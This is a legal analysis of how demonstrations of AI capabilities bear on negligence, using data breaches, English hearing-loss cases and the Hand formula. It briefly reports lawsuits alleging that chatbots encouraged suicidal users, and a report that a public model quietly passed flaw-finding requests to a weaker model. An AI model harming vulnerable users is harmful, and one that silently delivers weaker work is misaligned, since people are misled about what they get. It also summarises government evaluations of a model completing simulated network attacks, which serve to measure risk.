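# How demonstrated AI capabilities change what counts as negligence

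## Negligence, and what a demonstration can prove

Under the civil law of negligence, a person or firm that harms someone by failing to take reasonable care must pay compensation. Reasonable care is what a reasonably prudent person or firm would take in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the available technology, so judges and juries may expect more once somebody has shown that a machine can do something new. There have been many such demonstrations with AI models lately. The models find flaws in software and read medical scans, and several lawsuits allege that they have encouraged distressed users to kill themselves. Few of the resulting disputes have reached judgment, and American and English courts will have to settle most of them with rules much older than AI.

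Suppose a retailer's website runs on free, widely used software. An AI model finds a serious flaw in that software, and the model's developer announces the finding. The retailer does nothing. Weeks later, thieves use the flaw to copy the retailer's customer records, and the customers sue.

Apart from the AI, this is roughly what happened in 2017 to Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. A serious flaw in Apache Struts, software used by one of its websites, became public on 6 March, and the software's maintainers issued a free patch the next day. Equifax circulated the warning internally but, according to the consumers who later sued, never installed the patch. From mid-May to the end of July, hackers used the flaw to steal personal information about nearly 148 million Americans, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Northern District of Georgia Rules in Equifax Data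 Breach Cases* (2019).

### What the customers have to prove

The retailer's customers need to establish four elements:

- Duty: the retailer owed them reasonable care.
- Breach: its conduct fell short of that care.
- Causation: the shortfall led to the harm, and the link between the two was not too remote.
- Damage: they suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation.

Goldberg and Zipursky's *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (2001) found this four-part account in every American state, with perhaps two exceptions. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* gives nearly the same list for English law, with a separate entry for whether the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

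In an American court, the judge decides whether a duty exists and what standard of care applies. The jury then decides breach, unless, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, there is no triable issue of fact. The jury also decides most questions of causation and damage. In England, a judge sitting alone almost always decides all of these issues.

The claimant, the person who sues, carries the burden of proof on every element, so the retailer does not have to prove that it was careful. Newly Possible's *Torts notes*, written for law students, divide that burden into pleading the element, producing evidence of it and persuading the judge or jury. The usual standard is "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50 percent.

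Equifax initially disputed three of the four elements. According to Equifax Class Counsel's *Class Counsel Declaration ISO Motion for Attorney Fees* (2019), the company argued that Georgia law recognised no duty to safeguard personal information, that nobody had suffered a legally recognised injury, and that nobody could plausibly trace an injury to this theft. In January 2019 the judge largely refused to dismiss the case. The judge accepted that people who had already suffered identity theft, or had spent time and money guarding against it, had alleged real harm.

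Equifax is therefore useful authority on duty and damage, but not on breach. At that stage a judge takes the claimants' allegations as true, and the consumers' case then settled, so no jury decided whether leaving the patch uninstalled for more than two months was unreasonable.

### Failing to use AI and failing to guard against it

The retailer's customers could make two complaints about AI. One is that the retailer should have run a model over its own systems and found the flaw before the thieves did. The other is that, whether or not it used AI itself, the retailer should have expected thieves to have such models and fixed known flaws faster. The first complaint raises the question of when it is negligent not to use a capability, and the second raises the question of when it is negligent not to guard against one.

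Liability for failing to use AI is mainly a concern for professionals. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026) addresses it directly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group concerned with English law and new technology, published this statement in July 2026. According to the summary in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, and also for not using it when a competent member of their profession would have. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes one of the statement's examples, a solicitor in a large commercial case who never advises the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a mass of documents. Judges have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements, but very few AI cases have reached the courts, so the example is an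 untested prediction by well-placed barristers.

People who have never used AI can still be negligent if they fail to guard against it. This matters to exposed organisations, meaning those that others may attack or defraud with the help of AI. It also matters to developers (the companies that train or release models) and deployers (the companies and professionals that use those models in their own products or work). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending Californian case about a suicide, the claimants argue that OpenAI had a duty to build in protections for vulnerable users of ChatGPT. According to Mandagere, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised the user more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

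A single demonstration can show that a harm was foreseeable without showing that a precaution was available. If a developer announces a powerful model but keeps it private, nobody can blame a retailer for not running it. But the announcement may still have warned the retailer that thieves would soon have similar tools.

Using AI does not always count as the careful choice either. Security Boulevard's *Whack a Mole on Steroids* (2026) predicts that claimants' lawyers will attack companies for relying on automated AI scanning that they could not fully audit. It also gives a hypothetical example of a model that correctly finds a flaw and then installs a repair that corrupts databases or disables medical devices. The company using that model could face a negligence claim for having used it.

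### Four things a demonstration can prove

Suppose the customers' lawyer puts the developer's announcement in front of the jury. It could be evidence of several different facts, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing:

- The danger was foreseeable. If one model can find the flaw, thieves with a comparable model might find it too.
- A precaution was feasible, meaning that someone could have taken it at the time with the technology, access, skill and money available. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders.
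- The precaution was cheap. This needs a demonstration with a price on it, such as the cost of scanning a given amount of code.
- A safer product was possible. If a model can find the flaw after release, the software's maker could perhaps have found it before release.

Each of these helps the customers' case but doesn't prove breach. Breach is a judgement about what the retailer should have done, and a demonstration is only one of the facts that go into it.

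Liability for negligence requires an unreasonable risk, not just a foreseeable one. Every retailer with a website can foresee hacking, for example. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, gives the example of driving at night, which is always risky but usually not negligent, unlike driving far too fast at night on a winding residential road. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a court must also consider how likely and how severe the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

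In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic delayed the model's public release because of its hacking ability. So the demonstration showed what was feasible for Anthropic and those it gave access to, but an ordinary retailer could not have run the same search that week.

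Often the retailer could not have installed a fix, because none existed. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports that the model had identified an estimated 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software, and that only 97 of them, under 2 percent, were confirmed as addressed by 22 May. Anthropic described its pace of disclosure as relatively slow, so some maintainers had probably not yet heard about the flaws in their code. The Equifax claimants could point to a free patch that was available by a known date. A customer whose data leaked through a flaw with no patch would have to name some other step, such as isolating the vulnerable system or monitoring it more closely, and show that the retailer could have taken it.

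The law also takes time to require ordinary practitioners to do what researchers can already do. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) argues that a reasonable AI engineer has to know the techniques in common use, but does not have to adopt new research that is not yet well established in practice. If that is right, a striking demonstration may at first be rather weak evidence of what everyone else should have been doing, and become stronger evidence as the technique spreads.

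A demonstration rarely shows the full cost of a precaution. Running a model over the code may cost little, but somebody then has to weed out false alarms, write or obtain a repair, test it and perhaps take the website down to install it. American judges often use the Hand formula, which compares the full burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The price of the scan is only part of that burden.

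The retailer did not make the software, so proof that the maker could have shipped a safer version is evidence against the maker and does little to show that the retailer behaved badly.

Even together, these four facts would not prove causation. Selbst (2020) observes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence assigns liability where greater care could not have prevented the harm. If the thieves had also stolen an administrator's password and would have got in anyway, the unpatched flaw did not cause the loss.

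Ramakrishnan proposes that courts relax the proof of breach when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a child towards suicide. The claimant could then reach the jury on that behaviour alone, with no further evidence of what the developer did wrong. In its milder form, the proposal would only permit the jury to find breach. The malfunction must be the harmful event itself, so an earlier demonstration that some model could misbehave in this way would not be enough.

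### Where the duty runs out

Some claims fail before anyone looks at the demonstration, because the defendant owed no duty for that kind of harm.

One such harm is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. If the theft takes the retailer's website down for a week, a courier firm that loses a week of deliveries suffers this kind of loss. American courts often dismiss these claims. According to Choi, the usual reasons are that such losses spread widely and are hard to measure, and that the parties could have dealt with them by contract. Professional malpractice falls outside this rule against recovery, and data-breach cases have become a notable exception to it. Equifax raised the rule as a defence, but the consumers' negligence claims went ahead. In England, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the claimant generally needs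 a "special relationship" in which the defendant assumed responsibility. A solicitor's client usually has one, but a stranger who relied on a chatbot's investment tip may well not.

Courts similarly resist negligence claims for emotional harm without physical injury. Ramakrishnan writes that under existing American doctrine, a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent or a child severely distressed by a chatbot's highly sexualised conversations would recover nothing, even if the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend the duty to cover both. The best-known chatbot suits avoid this problem because someone died. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother sued over her son's suicide, the court let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew the risks when they released the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

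Third-party crime matters most in hacking and fraud cases, where someone other than the defendant always commits the act that causes the harm. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability* gives the traditional American rule that private persons have no general duty to protect others from criminals. Exceptions apply where, for example, the defendant had a custodial relationship or actively increased the danger. A company that gathers sensitive records and stores them badly fits such an exception fairly naturally, and the Equifax judge did find a duty. Developers of general-purpose models are further from the crime, and Legal IT Insider reports that the UK taskforce thinks they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. Lawyers can still argue about whether a criminal's misuse was foreseeable, and Choi notes that American courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable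 route of attack.

American states also disagree about whether foreseeability is part of duty or breach, which affects whether a judge or a jury weighs a demonstration. Many courts treat it as part of duty, so a judge who thinks the danger was unforeseeable can end the case early. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, removed foreseeability from duty in its Third Restatement of Torts and made it a factor in breach (Steenson, 2023). Under the Restatement's section 7, reprinted in Whitfield & Eddy's *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and judges make exceptions only for whole classes of case. In a state that follows this approach, the jury normally weighs the developer's announcement.

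### Judging the conduct or judging the product

Negligence concerns people's conduct, whereas in product liability a court can find a product defective without finding that any particular person was careless. The retailer in the example faces a negligence claim because it ran the software and sold nothing defective. The software's maker might face both kinds of claim. Whether a safer product was possible is central to the product liability claim, though the tests for a defect vary by jurisdiction.

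Choi points out, however, that notions of reasonableness now govern most American product liability, so in practice it often converges with negligence. It is also uncertain whether AI models are products. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. He adds that product liability would in any case not cover harms that involve no commercial sale, such as those from a stolen model or one that its developer uses only internally.

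Selbst argues that the liability of people who use AI depends on whether the technology is seen as a tool or as a machine that decides by itself. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic aid is using a tool, and malpractice law expects the doctor to understand it well enough to use it with care. If AI is seen as deciding by itself, attention shifts to the manufacturer. Selbst worries that users could then shed their responsibilities by buying a more advanced computer.

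### The order of the judgement

Where a duty exists, a court, lawyer or risk officer can take the rest of a negligence case in this order:

1. Establish what had been shown, to whom, and by what date. A demonstration in June cannot make the retailer careless in May.
2. Name the missed precaution. "Better security" is too vague to judge, whereas "installing the 7 March patch within two weeks" is something a witness can examine.
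3. Work out what that precaution would have cost, and weigh the cost against the danger as it looked before the theft.
4. Look at what other firms in the trade were doing, and at any published standards or statutes. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can lag behind.
5. Ask whether the precaution would have prevented the harm.

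## Fixing what had been shown, to whom, and by what date

English judges have been fixing dates like this for decades, mostly in claims by workers whose jobs slowly damaged their health. A worker may lose hearing over thirty years, while scientists learn more about noise and manufacturers start selling better earplugs. The judge must choose the year from which an employer who did nothing was negligent. AI develops faster, but the same method applies to it fairly well.

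### How courts have dated a duty

In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a factory worker whose job soaked his clothes in mineral oil every day died of scrotal cancer. His employer knew of this risk but had not warned its workers or arranged regular medical examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick's summary of an employer's duty was still accepted as the test by both sides in the UK Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Under this test, an employer may follow a general practice that has long run without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is still developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date with it and act on it without undue delay. An employer who knows more than most about a risk may have to take more than the usual precautions.

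In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984), Mr Justice Mustill had to use that test to fix a year. Shipyard workers had lost their hearing, and he asked when a reasonable employer would have noticed the problem, found a solution, weighed it up, bought ear protectors, persuaded the men to wear them and got the system working. One type of earplug reached the British market in 1951, but with so little publicity that even a very enlightened employer would only then have begun to wonder whether anything could be done. He thought 1973 was much too late, because by then the problem and several remedies had been well known for years.

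Mustill dated the duty from 1963, when employers had both notice of the danger and a feasible way of reducing it. In that year the Ministry of Labour published a booklet called *Noise and the Worker*, which left employers no excuse for ignorance, and reasonably effective earmuffs were already on sale. The first usable product had appeared about twelve years earlier. Mustill added that an employer must keep up to date, but that a court "must be slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow".

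*Baker* concerned quieter workplaces, the knitting factories of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire, where noise averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over the working day. A 1972 government code set the limit at 90 but stated that this would not protect everyone. By three to two, the Supreme Court held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a government consultation made stricter European rules generally known. The court allowed employers two more years to put protection in place, so their liability began on 1 January 1990. Mrs Baker worked in such noise from 1971 to 1989 and lost some hearing, but she received no damages. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the two dissenting judges would have held employers liable from the late 1970s.

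For two of the companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, the date was earlier, at the beginning of 1985. The trial judge found that by early 1983 their managers understood that noise below 90 decibels was harming some workers. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own files. In 1983, Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer had circulated a memorandum strongly recommending hearing protectors for everyone working at 85 to 90 decibels. At Pretty Polly, a memorandum of December 1982 included a table of the percentage of workers at risk at each noise level.

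The Supreme Court judges disagreed about whether this was fair. Lord Mance thought the two companies had discovered nothing new and had merely taken a stricter view of facts that anyone could read. He accepted that a firm should be held to its extra knowledge if its resources or diligence had produced new facts. Lord Dyson thought it was enough that the companies had concluded that the usual limit was no longer acceptable. No majority favoured changing the trial judge's date, so it stood. *Baker* is therefore fairly strong authority against a firm that has privately learned new facts, but weaker authority against one that is only more worried than its competitors.

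### Actual and constructive knowledge

Solicitors Journal's *Letting the dust settle* divides the inquiry into what the employer knew, what it ought to have known and what it should have done. The first is actual knowledge, which a claimant proves with emails, minutes and witnesses. The second is constructive knowledge, which means the law treats a defendant as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would have found out.

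Guy Warwick, one of the smaller defendants in *Baker*, had fewer than 400 employees, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code. It still got the same 1990 date as other average employers. At Quantum, another smaller defendant, a manager had known since 1982 that European officials were proposing a lower limit. The Court of Appeal thought this put Quantum in the same position as Courtaulds, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed, because hearing about a debate had not given Quantum's managers a better understanding of the danger than most employers had.

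A retailer whose head of security reads in the news about a powerful new AI model is in roughly Quantum's position. A company that has run the model on its own software and received a list of flaws is much closer to Courtaulds' position.

Neither kind of knowledge settles whether there was a breach of duty, and the Supreme Court quoted an earlier judgment by Brenda Hale on this point. An English court would be applying these cases to a data breach by analogy, because an employer controls the factory and sees the same workers every day, whereas a retailer may never meet its customers. American courts also ask what a defendant knew or should have known.

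### Grading the evidence

To date an AI capability, a lawyer needs a record of each demonstration that gives the model and its exact version, who ran it, the task and the conditions. The record should also include the dates of the test and of publication, the dates when other people's access to the model began and ended, and the price of using it. The developer knows the result from the day of the test, but outsiders usually can't know it until publication and may not be able to act on it until much later.

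Web pages change, so dated copies are useful. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, reproduces the figures from a page that Anthropic keeps updating. It is good evidence of what an outsider could have read on 23 May 2026.

The kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Notice | Feasibility |
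|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Specialists could see that the ability was improving | Very little, since the tasks are artificial |
| Developer's own demonstration | Strong if the press reports it widely | The developer could do it, with its own staff and budget |
| Outside test | Stronger, because the tester is not selling the model | Somebody else could do it under test conditions |
| Field trial | Shows the ability at work on real systems | Organisations with similar access and staff could do it |
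| Restricted release | Outsiders know that some firms already have the ability | Only the firms with access could do it |
| General availability at a known price | Ignorance becomes hard to excuse | Any customer could buy it, if it had people to act on the results |

The order is more reliable for judging feasibility than for judging notice, because a developer's announcement that leads the evening news may alert far more people than a careful field trial that only engineers read about.

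Benchmarks cited as evidence should also measure the ability that the complaint is about. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes code that exploits flaws, so the result helps a claimant who says a company should have expected faster attacks but is poor evidence that the company should have used the model to find its own flaws.

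A developer has an interest in making its product look impressive, but outsiders can check some of its claims. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it. The maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so other engineers could examine them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash.

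Field trials of Mythos Preview gave mixed results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. But in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more flaws partly because they were searching harder.

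This scepticism may not help a defendant, because if older models on public sale could have found the same flaws, a scan was feasible before April 2026. Epoch AI reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code, so a claimant would still want evidence of a full search with the older model.

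### Claude Mythos Preview, date by date

We can compare three firms: a partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for the model; a large retailer outside the programme; and a small shop that pays a contractor to look after its computers.

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations had access. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic did not plan a general release, but warned that similar capabilities would soon spread.

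Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their actual knowledge began earlier, on dates their own records would show. They could scan their code at once. The large retailer had notice of a general danger from 7 April, or very soon after. It could not run the model, but it could check how quickly it installed security updates. The date the shop had notice is harder to fix. A reasonable shopkeeper does not read AI developers' blogs, and would more likely hear about the danger from the contractor, an insurer or the government. The trial judge in *Baker* considered similar channels, and noted that neither factory inspectors nor insurers had ever raised noise with Guy Warwick.

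The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, then ran an outside test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73 percent of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

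The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, faced no defenders and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk. The test was therefore better evidence of danger to the shop than to the large retailer, although the shop was the least able to use such a model. AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. A claimant might compare this advice with *Noise and the Worker*, though a shop is less likely to see a technical institute's blog post than a ministry booklet written for employers.

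*Anthropic's Mythos sparks governance fears over cyber risk* (Knowles, 27 April 2026) quoted a security specialist who complained that most organisations could neither use the model nor test the claims about it. He also referred to reports of unauthorised access. If those reports were right, some attackers may have had the capability before most defenders did.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a second round of tests in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated attack in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview. From then on, nobody could reasonably treat the danger as one company's marketing, because models from two companies had completed the attack. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview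 is a reason to record which one was tested. Epoch AI found that some sceptics who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on results from the earlier version.

### The counts on 22 May

By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. These are the figures for the open-source scan:

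| Stage | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Checked by security specialists | not given | 1,752, of which 1,587 were real and 1,094 were confirmed as high or critical |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 14 percent. That rate is low, but many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Skadden's comparison of 97 fixes with 6,202 serious flaws does not measure this rate, because the 97 include fixes for minor flaws and maintainers had not yet heard about most of the 6,202.

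Findings counted at the early stages are weak evidence for a claimant. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, lists what a maintainer still has to check about each one, including whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, and whether someone had already discovered it.

The date of knowledge also depends on the person. A maintainer knows about a flaw from the day the report arrives. The retailer usually learns of it from a public advisory. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after discovery before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Ten of the 75 patched flaws had no public advisory, so a retailer could have got those fixes only by routinely installing updates.

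By this time the large retailer could also buy a scan of any software it wrote itself. Anthropic wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. About three weeks earlier it had released a scanning tool, Claude Security, to business customers on its Enterprise plan, and they had used it with a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A scan was little use to a shop that wrote no software and depended on its suppliers' updates.

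### From restricted access to wider sale

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. It also predicts that many other developers will have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. A company that read this prediction could hardly say in 2027 that attacks using such models had come without warning, although the prediction does not itself create a duty.

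A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its existing partners and a public version, Fable 5, to everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that such selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. According to teiss, a cybersecurity news site, when Fable 5 was asked to find software flaws, it passed the request to an older, weaker model. So the large retailer could buy Fable 5 from 9 June, but doing so did not give it the new model's ability to find flaws. A record that noted only "general release" on that date would be misleading.

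Three days after the release, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply with a US government order to suspend their use by foreign nationals, according to its statement as quoted by Willison (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* describes how Mythos 5 came back first for a group of American organisations, reportedly more than 100. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again at the end of June. A partner would have a complete answer to a complaint that it failed to run Mythos 5 in the third week of June, although Anthropic's older models had stayed available throughout.

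Access widened considerably on 21 August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Enterprise customers could run Claude Security scans on Mythos 5 at ordinary token rates. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not prompt the model directly. For a large company with its own code, this is probably the best date from which to treat a scan with a Mythos-class model as feasible. But Anthropic offered the tool for scanning code the customer owns, and the flaw in the example of the hacked retailer was in free software that someone else had written.

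From 6 October, security professionals on any paid plan could apply for one of three levels of access to the strongest models, according to Anthropic's support pages. The shop could now afford a subscription, but Anthropic would still have to verify the applicant, so in practice the contractor would have to apply. A more realistic route for a small firm was a security product with the model built in. Anthropic had said in August that its partners were developing such products. By November the price of the newest version had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price, according to Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Only vetted organisations could buy access at that price.

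Skadden expects claimants to cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what reasonable security looks like. They will need to show that the tools were available to a firm like the defendant, and then allow it some time to act. The two years in *Baker* are a doubtful guide, because Lord Mance acknowledged that there was little evidence on the point. He would have given Courtaulds only about nine months, since it had already surveyed its factories. Because a company can start a scan in an afternoon and thieves can steal a whole database overnight, a court would probably allow much less than two years. It would still have to leave time to check the results and test the repairs.

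### Results that only the developer has seen

A developer has actual knowledge of its test results from the day its staff see them, whether or not it publishes anything. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so in a claim about something the model did in March, the company could not argue that its knowledge began with the announcement. Private test results are also fresh facts of the kind Lord Mance had in mind, so even on his narrower view they could oblige a developer to take more than the average precautions.

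This seems to reward developers that avoid testing. The trial judge in *Baker* admitted that it was unattractive for firms with safety departments to be worse off than ignorant ones. Constructive knowledge reduces the advantage of ignorance. If a reasonable developer would have run a safety test, a court can treat a developer that skipped it as knowing what the test would have revealed.

Unpublished results prove much less against outsiders. As of 22 May, Anthropic had confirmed 827 flaws that it rated high or critical but had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. A maintainer could not have found this private list through a reasonable search, and publishing it later would not change what the maintainer should have known in May. The list might still help a claimant prove that a particular flaw existed on that date and that a model could find it.

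If Anthropic privately sent a partner a report about the partner's software on 10 April, the partner had actual knowledge from that day, even if the public heard nothing until July. A claimant will often learn of such a report only through disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side hands over its relevant documents. Pretty Polly's internal papers came to light this way, and a partner's scan logs could too.

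## Naming the missed precaution and weighing its cost

Once the retailer's customers have established what it knew and when, they have to name a precaution it should have taken. American claimants often lose at this step, and *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) gives several examples. In one, an object cut a boy in a Home Depot store while his older sister was rocking him on a roll of carpet. His parents could not say what the object was or what the store might have done to prevent the accident, so Home Depot won without a trial.

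Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, quotes a statement that a claimant must show both that some untaken precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require that precaution. The same precaution must meet both requirements. Suppose that installing updates faster would have been cheap but useless against this theft, and that rebuilding the whole network would have stopped the theft but been ruinously expensive. The customers cannot prove a breach by combining the low cost of the first with the effectiveness of the second.

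Lawyers can sometimes avoid naming a precaution by relying on res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) mentions a commercial airliner that disappeared without trace. The doctrine probably won't help the customers of a hacked company much, because hackers also break into companies that have taken reasonable care.

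### Choosing the precaution

Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a law school handout, tells lawyers to ask what could prove a breach for any given set of precautions. The answers differ a good deal:

| Missed precaution | What the claimant would have to prove | The defendant's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an AI scanning tool | A firm like this one could buy and use the tool by that date, and it would have found this flaw | The tool cost too much or raised too many false alarms |
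| Installing updates faster | A patch existed, and there was time to test and install it | The thieves struck before any reasonable deadline |
| Segmenting the network (dividing it so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest) | The division would have kept this intruder away from the customer records | Rebuilding a working network is expensive and interrupts business |
| Delaying a release | The maker would have used the extra time to find and remove the danger | Other users would have gone without the product |

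If a patch existed, the customers' best complaint against the retailer is probably that it installed the patch too slowly. They would have to prove that AI had made delay more dangerous, but not that the retailer could have bought an AI tool. If the flaw was unknown, a better complaint is that the retailer failed to segment its network, because segmentation limits the damage whichever flaw the thieves use. A complaint that a release should have been delayed applies to the software's maker or an AI developer, and it is still an open question whether releasing a model can itself be a breach.

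### Carroll Towing and the Hand formula

The usual way of weighing the cost comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. On 4 January 1944 the tug *Carroll* went to fetch a barge from a crowded row of piers in New York Harbor. A deckhand and a harbour master badly adjusted the lines holding another barge, the *Anna C*, and six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of government flour.

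Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was employed to look after it, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon. When the barge's owner, the Conners company, claimed for the damage, the companies responsible for the tug and the harbour master replied that Conners was partly to blame.

Judge Learned Hand reviewed a string of earlier cases about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it fails to take a precaution for which

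B < P × L

Hand did not put a number on the probability of harm, its gravity or the burden of precautions. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The harbour was unusually busy because of the war, and the bargee had no excuse for his absence. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight.

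The choice of precaution determined how much Conners could recover. A bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because nothing suggested that the deckhand and the harbour master would have listened to him. Conners therefore recovered in full for the propeller damage. But a bargee would have found the leak and called for help, so Conners bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

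According to *Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2023), state courts have often endorsed the formula, and courts in England, Australia, Canada, Ireland and Israel apply similar tests. But American jurors rarely hear of it. Grady points out that judges in ordinary negligence cases tell the jury to consider what a reasonable or prudent person would have done, without mentioning costs and benefits. Carroll Towing had no jury because it was an admiralty case.

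On Grady's account, American judges use the formula mainly to limit liability, by dismissing a claim or overturning a verdict if the precaution would have cost more than it was worth. If the precaution would have been worth its cost, the jury may find a breach but is usually free to forgive the defendant. An English judge sitting alone has to give reasons, and so has less room to forgive.

### An invented example

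Both sides of the formula have to be marginal, measuring only the change the missed precaution would have made. The burden is the cost beyond what the firm already spends. The benefit is the reduction in expected loss, since hardly any precaution removes a risk completely.

A hypothetical firm has a 3 percent chance each year of a data breach that would cost other people $20 million. Scanning its code with an AI model would cut that chance to 2 percent, so the scan is worth 1 percent of $20 million, or $200,000 a year.

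| | Year one | After the model's price falls 13-fold | Also counting false alarms and failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $780,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Staff to check the findings | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| False alarms and failed patches | left out | left out | $50,000 |
| Total burden | $900,000 | $180,000 | $230,000 |
| Reduction in expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
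| Does the formula require the scan? | No | Yes | No |

In year one, a judge who followed Grady's account would dismiss the claim. After the price fell, the case could go to a jury, unless the firm's lawyers produced evidence of the last $50,000 of the cost, which is easy to overlook because it isn't on any price list.

The scan's $230,000 cost should be compared with the $200,000 of expected loss it would have prevented. The firm's whole breach risk is 3 percent of $20 million, or $600,000, but two-thirds of that would have remained after the scan. A claimant who compared the cost with the full $600,000 would overstate the scan's benefit by $400,000.

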